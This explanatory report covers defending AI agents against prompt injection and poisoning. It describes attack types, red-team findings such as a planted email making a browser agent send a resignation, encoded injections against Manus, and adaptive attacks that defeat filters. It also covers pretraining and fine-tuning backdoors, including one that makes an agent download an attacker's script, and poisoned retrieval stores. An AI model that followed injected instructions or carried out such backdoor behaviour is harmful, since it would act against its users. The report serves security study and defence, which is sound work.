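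Outsiders are more likely to try something the designers didn't think of, and they have less reason to stop after a clean result. They are also expensive, so companies increasingly automate part of the work. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study of red-teaming on 100 generative AI products, which found that automation widens coverage but that people remain essential. The study also distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking, in which every product faces the same fixed set of attacks. Benchmarks make products easier to compare, but a product can do well on one and still be vulnerable to attacks the benchmark leaves out.

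### Attacks that common benchmarks leave out

Damianakis and Psounis measured what the benchmarks leave out. They merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and had a language model label 8,663 of them by how the attacker built the text. The model had to quote the words behind each label. Of the labelled instructions, 4,663 come from 13 benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust their attempts to its defences. As a check, the first author labelled 300 records without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels agreed closely, with an F1 score of 0.97 out of 1 for the six main types.

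The types are easiest to understand through one example, a request that an assistant send the meeting notes to an outside address. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one attack can combine several types.

| Type | What the attacker does | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Gives a command, or tells the model to drop its earlier instructions | 99% | 99% |
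| Structural spoofing | Formats the request to look like a system message or a tool's result | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | Encodes, translates or breaks up the request | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | Claims to be the boss, or says that it is urgent | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | Tells the model that it is in a game, a story or a special mode | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | Dictates the form of the reply, or forbids a refusal | 8% | 12% |

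AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn, which researchers often use to evaluate defences for agents, each contain only two to four of the six types, and none includes scenario framing. Only two of the sources cover all six types with genuine injections, and they have only 154 and 20 templates. A producer could therefore report an excellent score on a well-known benchmark without testing any encoded instructions.

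One benchmark, ASB, accounts for much of the gap in social engineering between the benchmarks and the competition. It supplies about 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates and contains no social engineering. Without it, the benchmark figure would rise from 29% to roughly 52%, compared with 67% in the competition. The gap for obfuscation would still be large, at about 9% in the benchmarks and 69% in the competition. However, the competitors faced filters that looked for suspicious text, which gave them a reason to disguise theirs. The table shows what people try against a defended assistant, whether or not it works, and only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective.

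Real incidents give less support for testing all six types. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 publicly disclosed incidents and found that none needed more than three types. Obfuscation appeared in only one, or two counting a documented variant. They note that the sample is small and leans towards systems connected to tools. Many of the incidents depended on the delivery, such as an instruction in a hidden comment or an image address that carried data out. A benchmark that varied only the wording would also miss those.

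They recommend that benchmarks include several examples of each type, along with attacks from people who can see and respond to a live defence, and that anyone reporting a result state which types it covers. This would also fix a weakness in the crosswalk. Of the 29 existing schemes they compared with their own, only eight had a category for structural spoofing. MITRE ATLAS had one, but the NIST taxonomy and OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection (LLM01:2026) did not. A producer could match its defences to the OWASP entry, write a test for everything the entry names, and still not test for structural spoofing, which three-quarters of the competition's attacks used.

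## Whether prompt injection can be prevented or only contained

David C doubts that a producer could ever finish testing its assistant against every known type of injection and repairing each failure. A parameterised query works because a database already handles commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, whoever wrote the text before it. Producers can train a model to prioritise instructions, or mark which passages are data, but he regards both methods as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

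He also thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous, because it encourages developers to expect a similar fix. He would rather they thought of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

### The confused deputy

In computer security, a deputy is a program that acts for people who have fewer privileges than it does. A confused deputy is one that somebody has manipulated into misusing those privileges. Suppose a reporting program can write to every folder on a company's server and lets employees name their own reports. An employee who has no right to change the payroll file enters that file's name as the report's name, and the program overwrites the file. The programmer can fix this by making the program check the employee's permissions before writing.

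The email assistant is a deputy too, since it can search company files that a stranger can't. Here the programmer has no such simple check, because the model's request for a file search looks the same whether the employee's words or the stranger's email prompted it. David C concludes that producers can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. He says a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

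He puts most weight on safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, whatever the model writes. He likes a rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't search the company's files, so an assistant shouldn't be able to either while it has the stranger's email in its context. It could still summarise the email, but it couldn't answer a supplier's question from the company's price list, which is one of the reasons companies buy assistants.

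His other recommendations are less strict. Producers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data, for example with XML tags. They should be wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about $10^{250}$ different texts of 50 tokens. An attacker will probably need several tries, so a run of failed tool calls in the logs may reveal an attack before it works. Developers and the managers who answer for the risk should know that no product removes it. He tells buyers to beware of any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

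### OpenAI and OWASP on living with the risk

OpenAI took a similar position two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), which compares prompt injection with online scams and calls it unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI says the nature of the attack makes deterministic guarantees difficult, so it tries to make attacks rarer and more expensive.

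OpenAI's main method is to find attacks before outsiders do. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent, rewarding the model when an attack succeeded. The attacking model drafts an injection, a simulator returns a record of how the agent would react, and the attacking model revises the draft. In one attack found this way, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the latest attacks it had found and released it to all Atlas users. It published no success rates from before or after the update, so customers can't tell how much the update helped.

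OpenAI also advises users to stay logged out of websites where possible, to read confirmation requests carefully and to avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to do whatever their emails require. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that the comparison with scams shifts responsibility to users, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only the company can repair its agent. This criticism is less fair where only the user knows what the task requires, but it is fair where the company could do the work itself. For example, OpenAI could make the logged-out mode the default for every task and ask before using an account.

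OWASP also recommends several layers of defence. According to its 2025 list, as summarised in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026), neither fine-tuning a model nor having it retrieve documents fully mitigates prompt injection. OWASP therefore advises producers to give tools only the privileges they need, filter inputs and outputs, require human approval for risky actions, and keep attacking their own products. Three of these four measures assume that some injections will get past the filters.

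### How CaMeL separates control from data

Other researchers accept that the model can be fooled but think the program around it can still offer guarantees. The best-known attempt is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

CaMeL uses two language models. One is privileged, which means that it can plan the use of tools, but it never reads outside text. The other is quarantined, which means that it reads outside text but has no tools. Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to send the March price list to the address in a supplier's latest email. The privileged model sees only this request and writes a short program, roughly like this:

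```
email   = latest_email(sender="supplier")
address = quarantined_model("Find the address for price lists", email)
file    = find_file("March price list")
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. If the email contains an instruction to search for the payroll file, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't search for anything. Because the steps were fixed before the email was opened, the attacker can't change the program's control flow.

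The attacker can still change the data. The instruction might make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the program would then send the price list there. CaMeL's second protection deals with this. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to extend the system, describes how the interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks these records and allows or denies the call. In the example, a policy could deny the email because the address came from an outsider's text and its owner isn't among the people allowed to read the price list.

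### What the protection costs

The usual test for such systems is AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent has to complete ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts despite hostile text meant to redirect it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all of the benchmark's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks.

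An independent test confirmed the security but found much greater drawbacks. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL with 15 openly available models, 13 of them small enough to suit an agent that runs on a company's own machines. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded (0.14%), 17 of them against a single model. But with no attack under way, the models completed an average of 24.9% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 59.4% without a defence. CaMeL also used more than three times as many tokens. Many of the small models couldn't reliably write a program that ran, and with one of them, 68% of attempts ended without a working program.

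Larger models might do better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as leading models get better at planning and writing code. Results from Xu and colleagues partly support this. Within one family of models, the share of attempts without a working program fell from 22.9% to 3.3% as the models grew, but there was no significant trend across all 15 models. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which tested a recent model on newly written cases, CaMeL cut successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5% but still completed only 27.5% of tasks.

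Xu and colleagues also built a simpler system, CapLite, in which the model doesn't write any security rules. The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside text. Ordinary code then blocks any action whose recipient, amount or destination the user didn't state in the request. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite used fewer tokens than an undefended agent. But it completed only 28.1% of tasks when there was no attack. In the example above, CapLite would have stopped at the supplier's address and asked the employee to confirm it. The researchers counted every such question as a failure, which lowers the figure a little, but most failures had other causes, such as a plan that left out a necessary step.

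### Six ways to build a narrower agent

CaMeL is one of several designs that limit what outside text can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six, all built on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that could do harm. The table applies them mostly to the email assistant.

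| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little through outside text, but the assistant can't summarise an email either |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice" | Get a hostile document counted as an invoice |
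| Dual LLM | A model with tools gives orders, and a model without tools does the reading | Change the values that the reading model finds |
| Code then execute | The model writes a whole program first, as in CaMeL | Change the content that the program handles, within its policies |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's own words before the model writes its reply | Plant instructions in the data, since this pattern is aimed at hostile users |

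Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the day's schedule to be emailed to their boss. With a fixed plan, hostile text in a calendar entry can't add a second recipient or delete a meeting, but it can rewrite the body of the email, so the boss might receive a false schedule or an insult.

All six designs give up generality. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. Their view is close to that of David C, who recommends both their paper and the CaMeL paper to designers. They differ mainly in what they want to prevent. David C is right that nobody knows how to stop the model from being fooled, but a producer can still stop a fooled model from taking certain actions, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue. OpenAI's browser agent is about as general as an agent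 can be, which helps explain why the company is pessimistic about guarantees.

### Information-flow control

CaMeL's records of sources and readers are a form of information-flow control, an older technique in which software labels data and tracks the labels as the data moves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that applies this technique with two kinds of label.

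An integrity label marks data as trusted, $T$, or untrusted, $U$. When the program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the worse label:

$$T \sqcup T = T, \qquad T \sqcup U = U.$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ stands for combining labels. A context that contains the employee's request and a stranger's email is therefore untrusted as a whole, and a policy can forbid the assistant from sending email from an untrusted context.

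A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. A combination gets only the readers that its parts have in common. If Ana and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both:

$$\{\text{Ana}, \text{Ben}\} \cap \{\text{Ben}, \text{Carla}\} = \{\text{Ben}\}.$$

Applied strictly, the integrity rule would make the assistant nearly useless, because reading one outside email would block most actions. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable that the planning model can pass along but not read. If the plan depends on what the email contains, a second model without tools reads it and returns a restricted answer. For example, if the employee wants a calendar entry for any meeting requested in the latest emails, the second model returns only yes or no, and the planning model then decides whether to create the entry. A hostile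 email could still cause a false yes, but it can't pass a new instruction to the planning model through that answer.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. An ordinary agent with no policies let 152 injections through, and FIDES with its policies let none through. They also report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies, which blocked many of the basic agent's actions. Both completed fewer tasks than the basic agent did without policies. The simple average over the four environments was about 84% for the basic agent without policies, 42% for it with policies, and 50% for FIDES with policies. Switching from GPT-4o to o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, doubled FIDES's lead over the basic agent to 16%.

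These systems can also be expensive to run. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) compares them on 17 tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. CaMeL cost $5.40 in fees for outside models and FIDES cost $76.07. The undefended agent had no such fees because it ran on a local model. The defended agents had five attempts at each task, which may account for some of the difference in token use between them and the undefended agent. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 41 defences of all kinds and finds that 33 need extra computing.

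### What the guarantees leave out

A guarantee about an assistant's actions doesn't cover the truth of what it writes. A hostile email can make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, or one that falsely says a payment is due today. If an employee believes the false summary, they can make the payment without any tool call breaking a rule. Costa and colleagues call attacks that only alter text "text-to-text" and don't count them as breaches of their policies. Xu and colleagues leave out an AgentDojo attack that only tries to put a sentence into the agent's final answer, because CapLite doesn't defend against it.

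The guarantees also depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, which required knowing in advance where the attacks would be. A real producer lacks that knowledge and might label every page in a company's shared folder as trusted, so a contractor's poisoned page would enter the planning model's context with full authority. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) calls for labels on stored memories, retrieved passages and the channels that show replies, which would cover more routes but give the producer more labels to get right.

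Most of these designs also leave a gap by trusting the employee's own request completely. If an employee copies a paragraph from a hostile web page into a request, these designs treat the attacker's instructions as the employee's own.

Finally, some useful tasks require the assistant to follow instructions in outside text. If an employee tells it to "deal with the requests in this email", the right actions depend on the email, so a plan made beforehand can't list them. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* finds that most current defences can't support such tasks, because they check each action against what the user said. Costa and colleagues count that the right steps depend on the data in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, but in more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. A guarantee against prompt injection may therefore make some products unusable while barely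 limiting others.

### Defences that train, instruct or filter

Many producers would rather keep a general assistant and make its model more resistant to prompt injection. They can add instructions to the prompt, train the model on examples of attacks, or screen its input for suspicious text. These defences are easier to adopt than a new design, and they often do very well on published benchmarks.

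The strongest evidence against relying on such defences comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. They argue that a fixed set of old attacks is the wrong test, since a real attacker studies the defence and adapts. They attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, using methods that learn from failed attempts. In one method, a language model rewrites the more promising attempts over many rounds. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

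Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers.

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded in a fixed test | Attacks that succeeded after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | Mark which text to trust, or repeat the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
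| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 2% | 96% |
| Three filters, from Protect AI, Meta and Google | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Not comparable | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Another filter | Not comparable | 71% |

The human participants broke the defence in every scenario they attempted. Nasr and colleagues compared them with the automated search on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these, while the humans collectively succeeded in all of them.

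These rates describe attacks tuned against a particular defence with plenty of computing power and, for the filters, access to the filter's confidence score, so they don't mean that 95 of every 100 hostile emails would get through. A stranger who writes to one employee gets much less feedback, but may be able to buy the same assistant and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger defence. None of the 12 defences separates control from data as CaMeL does, so the results aren't evidence against designs of that kind.

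Later work supports the same conclusion. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) covers injections written to resemble the normal documents of a field. Paraphrasing each document before the agent read it reduced successful attacks more than a commercial-style safety filter did, but no defence of this type removed the risk in financial tasks. A defence that halved the attack success rate on one model could have no effect on another, so a producer can't rely on results from a different model.

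More training data doesn't necessarily help either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may consist mostly of one attack repeated in slightly different words. Larger models aren't necessarily safer. In both model families where Xu and colleagues compared sizes, undefended agents followed injections more often as the models grew.

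*The Devil is in the Context* contains the best case for filters. A filter called PromptArmor let 7.5% of the study's new attacks through while the agent completed 90% of its tasks, compared with 27.5% of tasks under CaMeL. A producer would probably choose the filter on those numbers alone, but the attacks were fixed in advance, and results from fixed attacks can be misleading. Without any defence, none of the attacks in the older benchmark cases succeeded, while 17.5% of the new ones did. PromptArmor wasn't among the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so it's unclear how well it would work against an attacker who adapts.

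### Attacks on products in use

Vendors have added many of these defences to products, but researchers still get past them. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. One attack used poisoned memory, and the targets included Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome.

The order in which safeguards run can matter as much as their accuracy. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes an attack on Manus, an agent that users can connect to their email. Manus detected a plainly worded injection and warned the user. When researchers at Salt Labs disguised the hostile content in an unusual encoding, the agent decoded it and ran it as code before issuing a warning, which came too late to protect the user. Manus has since fixed the flaw.

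Products of the same type also differ a good deal. Huang and colleagues compared seven programs that connect language models to outside tools, most of them for software developers. They rated Claude Desktop low to medium risk, partly because it rarely acts without the user's confirmation, and Cursor, a code editor, medium to high risk. The ratings are qualitative and rely partly on other people's reports, so they are better evidence of which safeguards each product had than of how often an attack would succeed.

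### How small risks add up

A producer may be tempted to treat a low success rate as a solved problem. But repeated attempts add up, as they did for the attacker who sent 500 emails in the testing example. If each of $n$ hostile emails independently has a probability $p$ of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time ($p = 0.01$), the probability of at least one success in $n = 100$ attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. The probability reaches 50% after 69 attempts.

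| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If attacks become ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker must send ten times as many emails for the same chance. That would discourage someone writing each email by hand, but a program can send thousands. Attackers also seem to be trying more often. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google measurement showing that malicious injections on the web rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

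The assumption that attempts succeed or fail independently is rarely exact. An attacker gains nothing by sending the assistant 100 copies of an email that never works on it. If an email nearly always works, the attacker can send it once to each of the producer's customers and succeed with most of them.

Monitoring is worth the effort because it can limit the number of attempts. If 1% of attempts work and the producer notices the failures and blocks the sender after ten of them, the chance of a success is about 10% instead of 63%. The attacker can change addresses, but that takes time and may leave more evidence. Limits on access don't change $P$, but they reduce what the attacker gains. For example, an attacker gains little from an assistant that can read only one folder of timetables, even if every injection works.

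### Promises a producer can keep

Producers cannot truthfully promise that their models will never follow instructions injected by a third party, but they can make several narrower promises, most of which customers can check.

The firmest promises are about access. The email assistant's producer could promise that the assistant can't delete mail, or that no text in an email can make it write to an address the employee didn't enter. Such a promise holds if ordinary code enforces it, however badly the model has been fooled. A tester can check it by replacing the model with a program that only requests the forbidden action. If the code refuses every time, on every route to that action, the producer has kept the promise. The producer should also state the promise's limits, because a hostile email could still distort a summary.

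A promise about approval needs more careful wording. The producer can guarantee that the assistant will stop before it sends a file outside the company, show the real recipient and the file's name, and wait for a click, but not that the employee will read these details. Huang and colleagues describe how an attacker can slip a harmful request into a long series that a tired user approves all at once. The producer should therefore have the assistant ask for approval rarely, and only for actions that would be hard to undo. The assistant also has to ask before it acts, as the case of Manus shows.

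Third, a producer can promise to publish its test results. A claim such as "blocks 99% of attacks" is of little use when the same defence can score 2% on one test and 96% on another. The producer should publish the test details an auditor would need, whether the attackers could adapt to its defences, and what share of ordinary tasks the product completed. A customer may be alarmed to read that adaptive attackers succeeded in 5% of attempts, but can use that figure to decide which folders to connect.

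## Whether a producer can vouch for its data and models

A promise about poisoning is harder to test than one about access, because it concerns what other people did to data and files, sometimes years before the product went on sale. How much a producer can honestly promise depends on where the poisoning could have happened. The table lists four possible places for a producer that buys a language model and builds the assistant around it.

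| Where poison can enter | Who controls it | What the assistant's producer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data, the mass of web text from which a model first learns language | Anyone who can post on the web writes it, and the model's developer selects it | Only what the developer discloses about its sources and filters |
| Fine-tuning data | The producer, and any contractors who supply examples | Who supplied each example, and the examples themselves if there are few enough to read |
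| Downloaded model files | The developer that releases them and the site that hosts them | Whether the file is the one the developer released |
| Document stores and memories that the product reads while running | The customer, its staff and anyone whose text the product saves | Who can write to the store, and where each passage came from |

### How few documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the pre-training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, the attack seemed to become less practical as models grew, because larger models train on more text. The paper is by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

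Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest was trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each model's training data. Each document began with the opening of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the connection produces gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

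The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

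Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They got the same result when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

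However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more of a nuisance than a means of theft. Souly and colleagues also taught a model to switch from English to German, which is nearly as simple. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### Whether a backdoor survives later training

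Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. They pre-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models on only clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The poisoned data trained the models to download and run a script from the attacker's server whenever a file path contained the word "anthropic". Such paths would occur naturally on Anthropic's machines, so the attacker wouldn't have to send anything after the model's release.

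The backdoor survived. The largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. This measure favours the attacker, since a success rate of only about 8% on each attempt could produce the same figure:

$$1 - (1 - 0.08)^{32} \approx 0.93.$$

Still, an agent that handles many requests gives an attacker many attempts. The rate also rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they couldn't afford to train any.

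At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. When Hu and colleagues used 2,500 documents in a single training run, with a string of rare characters as the trigger, the command appeared for only 1.4% of requests. The evidence therefore does not show that 250 documents are enough to create a backdoor that can take over a computer.

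*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that later training removed most of the poison's effect. The poisoned text praised one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced this difference from 19 points to less than 3. Larger models kept proportionally less of the effect, the opposite of the trend Hu and colleagues found.

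One possible explanation is that a general preference can affect many conversations, which gives clean training more chances to change it, while a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. But this is only a guess, because the two teams also used different model sizes, training methods and measures.

### Getting poison past the filters

The NSA's 2025 data security sheet describes attacks through expired domains and Wikipedia edits. Graf and colleagues looked at a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment on a randomly chosen page would end up in a training dataset by multiplying three probabilities:

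$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

About 3.4% of the pages Graf and colleagues sampled had comments. On 71.9% of those pages, the comment remained after software extracted the plain text. Only 5.5% of the extracted pages then passed the filters for language and quality. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. The researchers simulated the comments to avoid harming real sites, so the true chance may be lower where sites block bots. They also tested advertisements, but the advertisement text never reached the dataset.

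Better filters would make the attack harder. If a developer added one that caught 99% of the poisoned pages still getting through, the attacker would have to try about 19 million pages. Records of origin are useful here, before training begins. A developer who knows which text came from comments can remove it, or give less weight to pages where strangers can post without logging in, as Graf and colleagues suggest. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates and treating newly added comments as a higher risk.

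The origin of data is a better clue to poisoning than its wording, because the most effective poison can look ordinary. Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison: fake chat transcripts in which the agent obeys the trigger, and ordinary prose, such as notes on a software change, that states the rule as a fact. In the experiment with file paths, the prose succeeded for 92.7% of requests and the transcripts for 3.2%. A filter that looked for transcripts would therefore miss the more effective poison.

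### Fine-tuning data and its suppliers

Producers can make much firmer promises about fine-tuning data, because they choose it and it is far smaller. Suppose 250 of 100,000 examples contain poison. A reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has a good chance of seeing at least one:

$$1 - (1 - 0.0025)^{1000} \approx 0.92.$$

A pre-training dataset of 260 billion tokens, with an average of 1,000 tokens per document, contains 260 million documents. If the same 250 documents were among them, a reviewer who read 1,000 documents would have about one chance in a thousand of seeing any of the 250.

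The reviewer also has to recognise poisoned data. A reply that approves a supplier's invoice looks like any other business email, so a careful producer would check it against the company's approval records. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker could work for one, though researchers know less about how practical this is.

Vetting a contractor reduces the risk but can't rule out one dishonest employee. The producer can prepare for that by recording who wrote each example and having a different person check some of them. If someone later turns out to be dishonest, the producer can remove that person's examples and retrain the model, which it couldn't do if it had recorded only the contractor's name.

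### What a signature proves

A published hash lets the producer detect a changed model file, but an attacker who controls the download site could replace both the file and the hash. To guard against this, the developer can sign the hash with a secret key, creating a digital signature that anyone can verify with the matching public key. The attacker can't produce a valid signature for a replacement file without the secret key.

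The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes that the team that trains a large model usually isn't the one that deploys it. It has a free tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, by Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues at Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer (2025), announced the first full release. The tool can also record each signing in a public log whose entries can't be removed, so developers can check the log for signatures they didn't make.

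The project's own description, *model-signing 1.1.1*, claims only that a signature proves nobody has tampered with the model "after training". A valid signature confirms that the file is the one its creators signed, but, like a hash, it can be valid for a model with a backdoor they never intended. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* therefore goes too far in claiming that a valid signature confirms that the model is "exactly what was intended by its creators".

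*From Model to Trust*, a 2025 SciPy conference talk, extends signing to datasets. A valid signature proves that nobody has altered a dataset since it was signed, but any poison already in the data will reach everyone who verifies the signature. If a signed model misbehaves and its signature is valid, investigators can still rule out a swapped file and concentrate on what happened before the signing.

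Customers of a hosted assistant never receive the model file, so they can't verify its signature. They have to rely on the producer's or an auditor's word that the servers run the signed model.

### Bills of materials for AI

In May 2026 the G7 (2026) published its first guidance on the kind of AI bill of materials that Lai and Spring had asked for. The guidance sets out minimum elements to add to an ordinary bill of materials. According to CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026), producers should document models, datasets, software components, providers and licences, among other dependencies.

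The guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in a note, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), that following it could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the text to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

A bill of materials is most useful after somebody discovers a problem. Suppose researchers find poisoned data in a popular collection of business emails. A customer with a bill of materials for each of its AI products can search them for the collection's name and know within minutes which products to switch off. Without them, the customer would have to ask every supplier and wait for replies.

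The search works only if the entries are more precise than "public web data". The assistant's producer may not know the sources if it bought the model from a developer that keeps them secret. It should then state in the bill that the sources are unknown, so that customers don't assume a blank entry means there are no problems.

### Poisoned document stores

An attacker can poison a document store without influencing any training. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on systems that, like the email assistant, search a store before they answer. Each malicious passage had two parts, one to make the search find it and one to make the model give the attacker's answer. The attacker couldn't see the store or query the model, and in one version knew nothing about the search software either. In that version, the first part can be a copy of the targeted question.

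Someone who wanted to redirect a payment could write "Which account do we use to pay this supplier?" followed by a paragraph giving the wrong account. The passage contains no instruction, so a filter for prompt injection could easily miss it. Zou and colleagues added five passages per question to a store of 2,681,468 clean texts, and the models gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions in one dataset. They judged the defences they tried insufficient, including paraphrasing and a check for unusual text. Their models included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now old.

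Later work suggests that 97% is far from typical. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when the search returns more poisoned passages than correct ones. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction in which the attack succeeded less often as the store grew from tens of documents to over a thousand. In *RAGuard* (2026), which used a different set-up, attacks on undefended systems succeeded 2.9% to 10.1% of the time.

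*RAGuard* also describes a layered defence that stopped every attack in its tests, though in some conditions it made the search somewhat worse at finding the right passages. But each condition had only 33 to 190 questions that the attacker could target, so a defence that let through several per cent of attacks could still have appeared perfect. A producer would have to test the defence with its own search software and a customer's files to learn what share of attacks would get through.

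Access control is the most direct defence, since an attacker who can't write to the store can't poison it. But if five passages are enough to poison it, a careless contractor or stolen password may be enough too. The producer can limit who may edit pages that contain bank details, require a second person to approve changes, and show the source of each answer, all of which a tester can check.

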